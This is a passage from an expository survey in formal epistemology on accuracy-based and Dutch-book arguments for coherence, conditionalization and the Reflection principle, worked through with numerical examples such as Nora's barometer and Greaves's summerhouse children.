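A related objection, from Aaron Bronfman, is that different strictly proper measures may favour different replacements. For the earlier credences of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in not-A, the replacements 0.685 and 0.315 are certain to be more accurate on the Brier score but not on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score's penalty for each claim is minus the logarithm of the person's credence if the claim is true, and minus the logarithm of 1 minus her credence if it is false. The replacements 0.71 and 0.29 are certain to be more accurate on the logarithmic score but not on the Brier score. Here 0.7 and 0.3 are certain to be more accurate on both, but in other cases there may be no replacement that does better on every acceptable measure. A person who hasn't settled on a measure could then say that every suggested change might make her less accurate on some acceptable measure.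 Levinstein mentions this objection but doubts that it succeeds.

### Tickets at every price

Levinstein's own answer to which measure to use is practical, and relies on a theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989. If someone offers you tickets that pay $1 if A is true, one at every price t from 0 to 1, you buy exactly those that cost less than your credence p. We then compare your results with what you would have earned if you had known the truth.

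If A is true, every ticket was worth buying. You missed those priced above p, and each of them would have earned you 1 − t. Averaged over all prices, your mistakes cost you

∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2.

If A is false, no ticket was worth buying. You bought those priced below p and lost t on each, which comes to an average of

∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2.

Each result is exactly half the Brier score for A.

The person with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A therefore loses an average of 26 cents on tickets for the two claims, while someone with credence 0.5 in each loses 25 cents. Suppose that each price applies to a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A. Below 50 cents both people buy both tickets, and above 60 cents neither buys any. Between the two prices, only the incoherent person buys, and she pays 2t for a guaranteed dollar. The average of these sure losses over all prices is

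∫ (2t − 1) dt from 0.5 to 0.6 = 0.01.

The extra cent therefore comes entirely from Dutch books. In this case, being certain to be less accurate is the same as being open to a sure loss, except for the units of measurement.

The same calculation applies outside gambling. In Levinstein's example, Alice loses 1 unit of utility if she carries an umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries one on a dry day, 4 if she gets wet, and nothing if she leaves it at home and stays dry. She should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 2/5, just as she should buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, provided the ticket's price in dollars is below her credence. Any choice between two options that depends on whether a claim is true has a threshold of this kind.

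If every threshold is equally likely and the stakes are always the same, the average loss from acting on a credence is proportional to its Brier score. If the important decisions have thresholds close to 0 or 1, the logarithmic score fits better. Schervish's theorem shows that nearly every strictly proper measure corresponds to some weighting of thresholds. A measure is strictly proper as long as every range of thresholds gets some weight. No weighting produces the plain differences that went wrong with the urn. The choice of measure also affects what evidence a person should seek. Suppose Alice can either learn who is pitching or take a 20% chance of learning the final result. She should look up the pitcher if she uses the Brier score, but take the chance if she uses the logarithmic score.

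### Whether accuracy is independent of practice

This weakens Joyce's claim to have left practical considerations behind. The strongest explanation of why the measures must be strictly proper is that they summarize what a person can expect to lose by acting on her credences. Levinstein accepts that someone may yet find a purely epistemic explanation. In *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler call the insistence on purely epistemic foundations "epistemic puritanism." They have also argued that measuring accuracy requires numbers that we can sensibly average. In ordinary decision theory, theorems about a person's preferences justify such numbers, and they think defenders of pure accuracy can't use the same method.

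But the two tests can give different results. The ticket calculation assumes that people buy whenever the price is below their credence, a rule Hedden rejects. By his method, the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would pay at most 50 cents for either ticket, so she would lose no more than her coherent neighbour, but her Brier score would still be 0.52. The accuracy test therefore detects a fault in her credences that the betting test misses. This helps only if the squared measure can be justified without bets priced by the rule Hedden rejects. Levinstein's approach can't supply that justification, since he assumes from the start that people are coherent, on the grounds that they would otherwise be open to Dutch books.

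Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, say that the two arguments rest on different, perhaps incompatible, conceptions of belief. On one, beliefs exist to guide action, and on the other they aim at truth. Someone who accepts only the second conception can still use Joyce's argument, but must defend its measure of accuracy without appealing to Schervish.

### Accuracy and evidence

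Accuracy can also seem to conflict with evidence. Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine that you know a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These are incoherent, so other credences, such as 0.55 and 0.45, are certain to be more accurate. But on the Brier score, every pair that is certain to be more accurate gives heads a credence other than 0.7, the credence your evidence supports. The sensible correction, 0.7 and 0.3, isn't certain to be more accurate, because if the coin lands tails it scores 0.98, which is worse than the 0.65 your present credences would score.

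One way to answer this is to judge credences by the known chances. Pettigrew has argued that a person should reject her credences if some alternative has greater expected accuracy according to every chance function she considers possible. With a 0.7 chance of heads, your present credences have an expected inaccuracy of 0.51, the dominating pair 0.465, and the sensible correction 0.42. This approach gives the right advice, but it requires a principle about deferring to chances that the original dominance argument didn't need.

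### Ten truths for one falsehood

Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote the argument about updating, published the best-known objection to judging beliefs by accuracy in 2013. Emily sees a child playing in front of her in a garden. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is q, each of them will come out to play with a chance of 1 − q/2. If she believes what she sees, q is 1, and she should have credence 0.5 that each of the others will come out. Her Brier score is then 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she manages to become certain that there is no child in front of her, she can also be certain that all ten will come out. Her score is then 1 + 0 = 1, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. Pursuing accuracy therefore seems to require her to deny what she sees.

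In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply that Greaves scores too few claims. Emily's credences commit her to a view on every claim that can be built from these eleven. For example, if she takes the bribe, she has credence 0 in the claim that there is a child in front of her if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out, but that claim is true. The eleven claims divide the possibilities into 2,048 cases. When Joyce and Weatherson score every claim that can be built from those cases, Emily's average Brier score is about 0.25 if she believes her eyes and 0.5, the worst possible score for coherent credences, if she takes the bribe.

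The reply works for this bribe because Emily has to become certain of a single, fully detailed falsehood. Joyce and Weatherson note that it doesn't cover every case. If she only had to lower a credence from 1/2 to 1/4 to gain knowledge about the ten children, their theorem would not apply, and they suspect that some bribes of this kind do increase accuracy. The reply also needs a rule about which claims to count, which Jennifer Carr has shown to be a real difficulty. If we add up inaccuracy scores, someone with credence 0.5 in both A and not-A can lower her total from 0.50 to 0.25 by having no opinion about not-A. If we average the scores, she does best by having no opinion about anything except a tautology.

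Selim Berker objects to trading one belief off against another, holding that whether a belief helps to make other beliefs true is irrelevant to its epistemic standing. Joyce and Weatherson reject this, using the example of Bojan, a forecaster who has credence 0.4 in rain next week and 0.4 in no rain. If he raises both to 0.5 and it rains, his credence in rain gets closer to the truth and his credence in no rain gets further away. The gain is larger than the loss, so his total inaccuracy falls from 0.52 to 0.50. Joyce's argument against incoherence depends on adding gains and losses in this way, and a ban on all trade-offs would leave Bojan with no accuracy-based reason to change.

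A narrower restriction would allow Bojan's trade-off, since his credences don't affect the weather, but rule out Emily's, since hers affect the children. Dominance also breaks down when beliefs affect the facts. Suppose a mind reader will make A true if your credences are exactly 0.8 in A and 0.1 in not-A. Otherwise, the mind reader will make A false if your credence in A is above 0.5 and true if it isn't. Your incoherent credences of 0.8 and 0.1 then earn an inaccuracy score of 0.05. The coherent pair 0.85 and 0.15 would be more accurate whether A is true or false, but if you adopted it, A would be false and you would score 1.445. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the dominance argument doesn't apply in such cases, much as bets are a poor measure of credence when they affect the outcome being bet on. Berker and Michael Caie take these cases as a reason to abandon the argument.

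Jason Konek and Levinstein suggest a third answer, that different principles apply to acts and beliefs because acts are supposed to change the world and beliefs are supposed to fit it. On their view, dominance is the right principle for credences even when it is wrong for acts, and Emily should get no credit for the children whom her false belief brings outside.

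## Updating on evidence according to a plan

A person's credences can be coherent both today and tomorrow, yet change overnight in a way that looks unreasonable. Suppose that tonight Nora has these credences about whether her barometer will fall overnight and whether it will rain tomorrow.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Barometer doesn't fall | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Her credence that the barometer will fall is 0.5, so her credence in rain given that it falls is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. She will look at the barometer in the morning. If it has fallen and she conditionalizes, she discards the bottom row and scales up the top row until it sums to 1. Rain is still four times as likely as no rain, so her new credence in rain is 0.8.

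But Nora thinks it would be rash to change her mind that much overnight, so she plans to move only to 0.6. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain are coherent, so nobody can use Ruth's kind of Dutch book against her tonight or tomorrow.

### Lewis's four bets

A person can lose money on bets placed before and after a change of mind without being irrational. *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* (Gallow 2019) describes someone with credence 0.6 in a claim who pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. New evidence then lowers her credence to 0.4, and she pays another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false. She has paid $1.20 for tickets that together pay exactly $1, but she has done nothing wrong, because no bookie could have known in advance which way the evidence would go. To expose a fault in her, a bookie needs a Dutch strategy, which is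 a plan of bets, fixed in advance, that makes her lose whatever happens.

David Lewis worked out such a strategy for people who plan not to conditionalize. In Lewis (1999), *Why conditionalize?*, he recalls writing it up in 1972 as a course handout, in the belief that the argument was already well known. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with his permission. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bookie begins by selling three tickets, which Nora buys tonight at prices that match her credences:

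1. For 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains.
2. For 40 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if the barometer doesn't fall.
3. For 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the barometer falls.

If the barometer has fallen by morning, the bookie makes a fourth bet. He pays Nora 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. That price matches her new credence.

| Outcome | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 (sold) | Total |
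|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't fall | −40¢ | +40¢ | −10¢ | – | −10¢ |
| Falls, rain | +60¢ | −40¢ | +10¢ | −40¢ | −10¢ |
| Falls, no rain | −40¢ | −40¢ | +10¢ | +60¢ | −10¢ |

Tickets 1 and 2 together work like an 80-cent ticket on rain, with a full refund if the barometer doesn't fall. If it does fall, Nora sells that ticket for 60 cents, 20 cents less than she paid. Ticket 3 spreads that 20-cent loss over both cases. If she had planned to move to 0.9 instead, the bookie would have reversed every bet. Her loss always equals the gap between her conditional credence and her planned credence, multiplied by her credence that the barometer will fall. The bookie needs only her credences, her plan and a look at the barometer when she looks, so he has no information that she lacks.

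In Lewis's explanation, a pair of ordinary bets made tonight and a plan for betting tomorrow each have the same results as a bet on rain that is void unless the barometer falls. Nora prices the pair at 80 cents and the plan at 60. This resembles the football fan's two prices for the same thing, but Nora has one price tonight and plans to have the other tomorrow, so it is less clear that she is being inconsistent.

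In 1987 Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that no Dutch strategy of this kind works against a coherent person who plans to conditionalize. If Nora plans to move to 0.8, any bet she accepts after seeing that the barometer has fallen will have an expected value of zero or more by her credences at that time. Tonight she has credence 0.5 that it will fall, so accepting that bet if it falls has half that expected value, which is also zero or more. The same goes for bets she would accept if it doesn't fall. The whole series therefore has an expected value of zero or more tonight, so she can't lose in every case.

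Pettigrew (2020) proves a more general result in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*. A person is open to a sure loss of this kind exactly when her present credences are not a weighted average of the credences she might have later. Nora's present credence that the barometer will fall and it will rain is 0.4. Her plan would change this to 0.6 if the barometer falls and to 0 if it doesn't. These must be weighted equally, because she is now 0.5 confident that the barometer will fall and will later be certain whether it did. Their average is 0.3, not 0.4. If she planned to conditionalize, her later credence would be 0.8 or 0, and the average would be 0.4.

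### The value of looking

Nora may never meet a bookie, but her plan can still leave her worse off. Suppose she is giving a lunch tomorrow. Lunch in the garden is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and nothing if it rains, and lunch indoors is worth 3 either way, so she will choose the garden if her credence in rain is below 0.7. If the barometer doesn't fall, her credence in rain will move to 0.2, as conditionalization requires. The table shows what she would choose under each plan and what each choice is worth by her present credences.

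| Plan | Barometer falls | Doesn't fall | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look | Garden, 2 | Garden, 8 | 5 |
| Look and conditionalize | Indoors, 3 | Garden, 8 | 5.5 |
| Look and move to 0.6 | Garden, 2 | Garden, 8 | 5 |

Given what she believes and wants tonight, planning to conditionalize is best. She expects planning to move to 0.6 to be worse only for decisions whose threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If lunch indoors were worth 6, the threshold would be 0.4, and she would go indoors after a fall under either plan. So she expects conditionalizing never to be worse and sometimes to be better. This is a weaker objection to the plan to move to 0.6 than a sure loss would be, but it doesn't require anyone to bet.

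The same reasoning explains why free information is worth having, a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The expected value of any option Nora might choose without looking is the sum of two parts, one for the case where the barometer falls and one for the case where it doesn't. If she looks and conditionalizes, she will choose the best option in each case, so neither part can be smaller than before. Looking therefore can't lower her expected value, and will raise it if some reading would lead her to choose a strictly better option.

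This assumes that looking has no disadvantage in itself, that it doesn't affect the weather or the lunch, and that she will respond well to what she sees. Suppose she would change her credence in rain to 0.2 if the barometer fell and to 0.8 if it didn't. She would then choose the garden when it was worth 2 and go indoors when the garden was worth 8, for an expected value of 2.5. She would do better not to look at the barometer.

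The plan to conditionalize is best only among plans that Nora could follow using what she will learn. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, points out that the best plan of all would be to believe every truth and no falsehoods, whatever the truth turned out to be. Nobody is irrational for failing to carry that out, so the comparison has to exclude it.

### Plans and changes of mind

Lewis's argument counts against Nora because she has decided tonight what she will do. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that it doesn't apply to someone who hasn't decided in advance. Suppose Nora has no plan, and in the morning she finds herself 0.6 confident of rain. The bookie could not have known the night before whether to sell her the three tickets or buy them from her. If he had sold them and she had moved to 0.9, she would have sold him the last ticket for 90 cents and finished 20 cents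 ahead.

It also doesn't apply to someone who sincerely plans to move to 0.8 but moves to 0.6 on impulse. She may be making a mistake, but no strategy fixed in advance guarantees that she will lose. According to Pettigrew, careful statements of conditionalization therefore concern the plans or dispositions a person has before the evidence arrives, not directly the change she then makes. The accuracy argument for conditionalization left the same gap, and closing it requires the further premise that a rational person carries out her best plan. Someone who thinks that rationality depends only on present mental states will ask why last night's plan should bind Nora this morning.

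However, the bookie can exploit Nora even if she is unsure she will follow her plan. Suppose she thinks that, if the barometer falls, she is as likely as not to move to 0.6. Her credence that both will happen is then 0.25. If she thinks her own reaction has no bearing on the weather, her credence in rain given both is still 0.8. The bookie can make the bets depend on both events, and she then loses 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 cents, whatever happens. For this he must be able to tell what her credence is in the morning, and the bets now treat her future opinion as evidence, which is the subject of the Reflection principle.

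In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) argues that conditionalizing is a good disposition but a bad plan. We naturally judge a plan by how things would go if we carried it out, which can favour unreasonable plans when a person's beliefs affect the facts, as Emily's did with the summerhouse children.

Nora's beliefs don't affect the weather, so this gives her no reason to prefer another plan. Horowitz also worries, more generally, that a plan for what to believe on learning E takes effect only if you learn E, and E may be true without your learning it.

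### Lessons that overlap

Nora will learn either that the barometer fell or that it didn't. Lewis's argument works only if, as here, exactly one of the things a person might learn is true. Gallow shows what happens when more than one of them can be true at once.

In Gallow's example, an object in a room is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and your credence in each is 1/3. When you go in, you will either feel the object's shape in the dark or see only its colour in the light. A friend who has been inside tells you truthfully that you will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical.

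If you conditionalize, learning that it is green rules out the blue sphere, and learning that it is spherical rules out the cube. Either way, your credence in the green sphere rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the object is the green sphere. A bookie can buy one from you beforehand for about 33 cents and sell you one afterwards for 50 cents, so you lose about 17 cents in every case. In Pettigrew's terms, your earlier credence of 1/3 can't be an average of your possible later credences, which are both 1/2.

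You could avoid the loss by taking into account which fact you learned. Suppose that if the object is a green sphere, you are equally likely to learn its colour or its shape. Your credence that you will learn "green" is then 1/3 for the cube plus 1/6 for the green sphere, which makes 1/2. Given that you learn "green", your credence in the green sphere should be 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is still 1/3, so the bookie gets nothing. Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield recommend conditionalizing in this way, on the claim that you have learned E instead of on E itself.

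Defenders of Lewis can say this is ordinary conditionalization done properly. Anyone who feels a sphere in the dark knows that she has learned its shape and not its colour. The lessons "I learned that it is green" and "I learned that it is spherical" can't both be true, so Lewis's argument applies to them. Lewis had in mind lessons that describe a person's experience in full detail. Gallow answers that we never learn that much. When you look at the night sky, you don't learn exactly how many stars are in view. Gallow also holds that we can't always tell what our evidence is.

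The second point is controversial, though externalist philosophers accept it. Zendejas Medina illustrates their view with a person who is about to open her eyes. If she sees her hand, she learns that she has a hand. If a demon deceives her, she learns only that she seems to see one, and she can't tell that this is all she has learned. Suppose her credence that she has a hand, given that she seems to see one, is 0.9. Conditionalizing will raise her credence to 1 if she has a hand and leave it at 0.9 if the demon deceives her. Before she opens her eyes, the bookie pays her 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she has a hand, with the sale void if she doesn't seem to see one. Afterwards, the bookie sells her an identical ticket at her new price. She loses ten cents if she has a hand and breaks even otherwise.

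Gallow uses the coloured object to show how serious the conflict is. If your friend had said that you would learn either "green" or "blue", the lessons would not overlap, and by Lewis's argument learning "green" should take your credence in the green sphere to 1/2. If she had said "cubical" or "spherical", learning "spherical" should do the same. If the right response depends only on your earlier credences and on what you learn, you should also move to 1/2 when the possible lessons are "green" and "spherical", which makes you exploitable. So either the right response also depends on what you might have learned instead, or being exploitable isn't always irrational. Conditionalization as usually stated doesn't depend on what you might have learned, so Gallow concludes that its supporters can't rely on Lewis's argument.

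Zendejas Medina tries to save conditionalization for externalists by changing the premise about carrying out plans. On his view, you are required to carry out a plan only if you have learned that its condition holds. The deceived person has learned that she seems to see a hand, but she hasn't learned that this is all her evidence. She should therefore follow the best plan for the case where she seems to see a hand, which is to conditionalize on that. This gives her a reason to conditionalize but doesn't stop the bookie from exploiting her, so it doesn't rescue the sure-loss argument. In a later essay, *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow instead holds that externalists should replace conditionalization with a different rule.

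None of this helps Nora, because she knows what she will see and will know that she has seen it. Lewis's argument therefore fully applies to her plan.

### Mistaken lessons and lessons with no prior credence

Lewis also assumed that whatever a person learns is true. Suppose Nora and the bookie both misread the barometer and become certain that it fell when it didn't. She paid 90 cents for her three tickets, and the second pays her 80. The bookie also buys the rain ticket from her for 60 cents. If it stays dry, she is 50 cents ahead, so the four bets no longer guarantee a loss.

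Michael Rescorla repairs the strategy in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022). The bookie makes the last offer whatever he and Nora come to believe, and refunds it if the barometer didn't actually fall. If Nora is certain that it didn't fall, she expects a refund, so she doesn't object to the bet. If it did fall, she has bought a rain ticket for 80 cents and sold one for 60, and ticket 3 reduces her loss to ten cents. If it didn't, the rain bets cancel and she loses the ten cents she paid for ticket 3. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla extends Skyrms's converse in the same way, so a coherent conditionalizer is safe from a sure loss even when she may be mistaken about the evidence.

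Another gap concerns evidence that had a prior credence of zero. If Nora treats air pressure as a quantity that can take any value in a range, her credence that it will have one exact value is normally zero. Conditionalizing on that value would then mean dividing zero by zero. This often happens in science, where models let people learn a measurement's exact value. In 1933, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov dealt with the problem by defining conditional probabilities for all the possible values together, so that over any range of values they average out to the probabilities a person started with.

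In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla proves that in the situations Kolmogorov's rule covers, following it is the only way to avoid a sure loss. The proof assumes countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected. Rescorla does not conclude that the rule is the right one for belief, because a practical defect need not be an epistemic one.

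A more recent challenge comes from "if" sentences. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die, and consider the claim that if it landed on 1, 2 or 3, it landed on 2. Most people would give this claim a credence of 1/3, so their credence that the claim is true and the die landed on an even number can't be higher than 1/3. Since their credence in an even number is 1/2, their credence in the claim given an even number is at most 2/3. But if they learn that the number is even, they will be certain of the claim, because 2 is the only even number among the three. This natural response violates conditionalization, so it seems to expose them to Lewis's strategy.

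McNamara and Zhang (2024), in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, argue that Lewis's argument rests on a hidden assumption, and that without it the betting results support conditionalization only in special cases. In the die example, the bookie could run into trouble because his profit depends on the early and late bets being about the same claim, and an "if" sentence may not express the same claim once a person has learned something new.

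## Whether beliefs must agree with one's later beliefs

Nora's plan exposed her to a sure loss because she had decided on it in advance. But people also foresee changes of mind that they haven't decided on, as when they expect to forget something or suspect that somebody will talk them into an opinion. In 1984 van Fraassen argued that a rational person's present beliefs must agree with the beliefs that result from these changes too. His principle, called Reflection, says that your credence in a claim, given that you will later have credence r in it, should be r.

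Under the Reflection principle, if you are certain that tomorrow you will be 0.9 confident of something, you should be 0.9 confident of it today. If you think you are equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.3, you should be 0.6 confident today, the average of the two. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes a person who obeys the principle as treating her future self as an expert.

Deferring to one's later beliefs is often sensible. Suppose Nora is sure that she will conditionalize on what the barometer shows. She will become 0.8 confident of rain tomorrow only if the barometer falls, and her credence in rain given that it falls is already 0.8. So her credence in rain, given that she will later be 0.8 confident of it, is also 0.8. The principle is controversial when a person distrusts whatever will change her mind.

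### Van Fraassen's bets

Suppose Nora is 0.75 confident that her brother will come to lunch on Sunday. A gloomy but very persuasive friend, who knows nothing about the brother's plans, may telephone this afternoon, and Nora has credence 0.2 that by this evening she will be only 0.5 confident that he is coming. Reflection requires her present credence that he will come, given that her confidence falls to 0.5, to be 0.5. But it is still 0.75, because the friend's gloom has no bearing on what her brother does.

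In the morning, a bookie sells her two tickets at prices that match her credences:

1. For $1, a ticket that pays $5 if her credence this evening is 0.5.
2. For $15, a ticket that pays $20 if her brother comes, with a full refund if her credence this evening is anything other than 0.5.

If her credence has dropped to 0.5 by the evening, he makes one more bet, paying her $10 for a ticket that pays him $20 if her brother comes.

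| Outcome | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence isn't 0.5 | −$1 | refunded | – | −$1 |
| Credence is 0.5, brother comes | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| Credence is 0.5, brother doesn't come | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |

The bets work like Lewis's, with "her credence this evening is 0.5" in place of "the barometer falls". By the same formula, her loss is 0.25 × 0.2 × $20, or $1.

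Mahtani gives an example in which the later credence is too high, so the bookie reverses the bets. Delia is 0.7 confident that kebabs are healthy. She has credence 0.2 that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and 0.9 confident that they are healthy. With a £1 stake, she loses 4p for certain. In both cases, the bookie needs to know only the person's credences at the time of each offer.

### A forgotten dinner and a drug

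Most philosophers nevertheless think Nora and Delia are right to discount the opinions they expect to have. The two best-known examples are from 1991.

William Talbott's example is about memory. A woman had spaghetti for dinner last night and is 0.99 confident of it. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten this meal, so she will then be 0.1 confident that she had spaghetti on that date. Reflection requires her to be 0.1 confident now.

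Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms but has no other effect. If you are certain that you will take the drug in the next hour, Reflection requires you to be 0.99 confident now that you can fly. Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that obeying the principle here would be a mistake about the evidence, because you have good evidence that your later belief will be unreliable.

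Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of these examples to the story of Ulysses, who knew he would lose his judgment when he heard the Sirens' song. Van Fraassen answered his critics with a more general account of how people form opinions that does not rely on Dutch books.

A bookie could take 89 cents from the woman who ate spaghetti by selling her a ticket today for 99 cents that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night, then buying it back in a year for 10 cents. But he would have to remember what she has forgotten. Christopher Hitchcock, who devised the waking bets for Sleeping Beauty, argued that losing money this way doesn't count against her, because the bookie uses information that she lacks. Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, adds that a bookie who had forgotten too wouldn't know whether to buy or sell. If the bookie reminded her of the first bet,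 she could infer that she had once been very confident about the spaghetti, so she would raise her credence and refuse to sell.

The drug case differs from forgetting because the drug leaves your memory intact. If your credence that you can fly is 0.001, you will sell for a tenth of a cent a ticket that pays $1 if you can fly. An hour later, when the drug has raised your credence to 0.99, you will pay 99 cents to buy it back. The bookie knows nothing that you don't. So Hitchcock's reply deals with forgetting but, as he accepted, not with every counterexample to Reflection.

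### Two people who disagree

Christensen himself responded by questioning what a sure loss over time could show. Suppose Ana and Ben share a bank account. Ana is 0.5 confident that tomorrow will be cloudy, and Ben is 0.9 confident. Ana will pay £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if it isn't cloudy, and Ben will pay £9 for a ticket that pays £11 if it is. Together they spend £14, so the account loses £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it isn't.

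A bookie can do this to any two people who disagree, but disagreeing doesn't make either of them irrational. Bradley uses the same figures for one person whose credence changes from 0.5 on Sunday to 0.9 on Monday. Christensen asks why we should judge that person more harshly than Ana and Ben. Having inconsistent beliefs at different times may be no worse than changing your mind. We would first need an independent reason to think that her present and future beliefs ought to agree, and the bets don't give us one.

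This would defeat van Fraassen's argument, but also Lewis's argument for conditionalization, which many philosophers want to keep. Briggs objects that people need some agreement between their earlier and later selves to make inferences and plans. This agreement shouldn't be so strict that they can never change their minds, but it should rule out ways of revising beliefs that make no sense by their present standards.

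The comparison also fits van Fraassen's case better than Lewis's. Nora's plan for the barometer conflicted with a conditional credence she had on the same evening. The case of Ana and Ben has no equivalent conflict, because Ana doesn't decide what Ben will believe. When Nora only predicts that her friend will talk her down, she is in the same position as Ana. She knows what someone else will think about her brother, and she disagrees.

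Bradley offers a more general account of how a person's beliefs at different times should fit together. On this account, her earlier and later selves should agree about which of them is better placed to judge, and the other should defer to it. So someone who expects to learn something should defer to her later self, while someone who has forgotten something should defer to her earlier self. Neither is open to what Bradley calls an explicit Dutch strategy, in which she knows the terms of every bet whenever she makes one.

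A person is open to an explicit Dutch strategy only if neither her earlier nor her later self defers to the other. Bradley's clearest case is someone who knows she is about to undergo a conversion that will lead her to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Her earlier and later selves distrust each other's opinions. Each bet therefore reduces the loss she expects at the time, so she accepts both, even though she can see that together they will lose her money.

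A person can be incoherent over time on Bradley's definition and still be rational at every moment. Suppose she is certain that an irrational conversion will soon raise her credence in some claim, but her credence in fact rises because she learns something new. She had good reason not to defer to her later self, and her later self responded correctly to the evidence.

### Keeping one argument and dropping the other

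Several philosophers have looked for a difference between the two sets of bets that would let them accept Lewis's argument and reject van Fraassen's.

Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its denial is incoherent, because her beliefs can't both be true. Self-doubt is believing that one has such a pair of beliefs. A person who believes this is bound to be wrong, either about her own mind or about one of the two claims, but her belief about herself could be true, and she may have very good evidence for it.

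To apply this to bets, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks how they would have turned out in other possible circumstances, including ones in which the person had different beliefs. Ruth's two tickets together cost $1.02 and pay $1 whatever she believes. Nora's tickets on her brother, however, could have won. If her friend never telephones, she ends the day with tickets 1 and 2 and is down $1. But if her credence had been 0.5, ticket 1 would have gained her $4, and ticket 2 another $5 if her brother came. She loses money only because her own beliefs determine both which bets she makes and how they turn out. In Briggs's terms, this shows self-doubt and not incoherence.

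The same reasoning seems to rescue the person who plans not to conditionalize. If the barometer doesn't fall, Nora ends up with Lewis's first three tickets, which would have gained her 30 cents if the barometer had fallen and it had rained. To avoid this result, Briggs adopts Lewis's assumption that a person can't be mistaken about her evidence, and counts only circumstances in which what she learned is true. Nora learned that the barometer didn't fall, so circumstances in which it fell don't count.

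In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Mahtani argues that this assumption undermines the distinction, because people sometimes know their own credences. Somebody might offer Nora a bet on her brother that evening, and her reaction might show her that she is still 0.75 confident. She has now learned that her credence isn't 0.5, so we can't consider what would have happened if it had been. Her bets then lose in every circumstance that counts, and Briggs's test classifies her as incoherent. But merely learning something true about herself can hardly have made her incoherent.

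Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani, arguing that a coherent person must be certain that she will conditionalize. Mahtani thinks this is too demanding. Suppose an expert tells a woman watching a chess game that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She runs through the moves quickly and correctly works out which player it is, but she isn't quite certain of her reasoning. So for all she knows, she has failed to conditionalize, but it would be unreasonable to call her incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the arguments for conditionalization and Reflection either both succeed or both fail.

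### Bets on one's own beliefs

Mahtani later tried to block the argument for Reflection with her own test of whether a person's bets would lose under every interpretation. In one of her cases, which doesn't involve time, Charlotte is 0.75 confident that London is a capital city, but only 0.8 confident that her credence is 0.75. She will therefore sell a ticket for 80p that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75. Her credence is 0.75, so she loses 20p, and a bookie who knew only her credences could predict the loss.

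If this counts as an ordinary Dutch book, anyone who isn't certain of her own credences is irrational. Mahtani finds this as hard to believe as Reflection. Her test doesn't count Charlotte as irrational, because "credence" could have meant something else. If it meant half of a person's actual credence, the claim Charlotte bet on would be false, and she would keep the 80p. Nora's bets about her brother can also win under this reading, because ticket 1 is about her credence.

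The words "the barometer falls" could also have meant something else, so it is hard to see how Lewis's bets could pass Mahtani's test. She leaves open whether they do. Her test may therefore rule out the unwanted argument without keeping Lewis's.

In *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, Pust raises two further objections. One is that the test misses obvious failures of rationality. Someone might be 0.4 confident that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cath, but only 0.2 confident that Ann is taller than Cath. She seems as incoherent as Ruth. But her bets don't lose under every interpretation, because if "taller than" meant "next to", Ann could be next to Bea and Bea next to Cath without Ann being next to Cath.

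Pust's other objection is that "credence" may be a logical word. Logicians have developed logics of belief and credence, and of words such as "I" and "now". If these count as logic, we can't reinterpret the words in "my credence now is 0.75", and Charlotte's bet is a sure loss after all. Mahtani could define logic more narrowly, but she would then have even more trouble with claims such as "if an act is obligatory, it is permissible", which a rational person shouldn't doubt. Pust discusses only Charlotte's case in detail, but argues that the same applies to Reflection because Mahtani gives the same reply to both. He also denies that it is absurd to require people to know their own credences. Mahtani compares this to knowing one's own blood group, but people can't find out their blood group by introspection, and their blood group has no bearing on whether their beliefs are rational.

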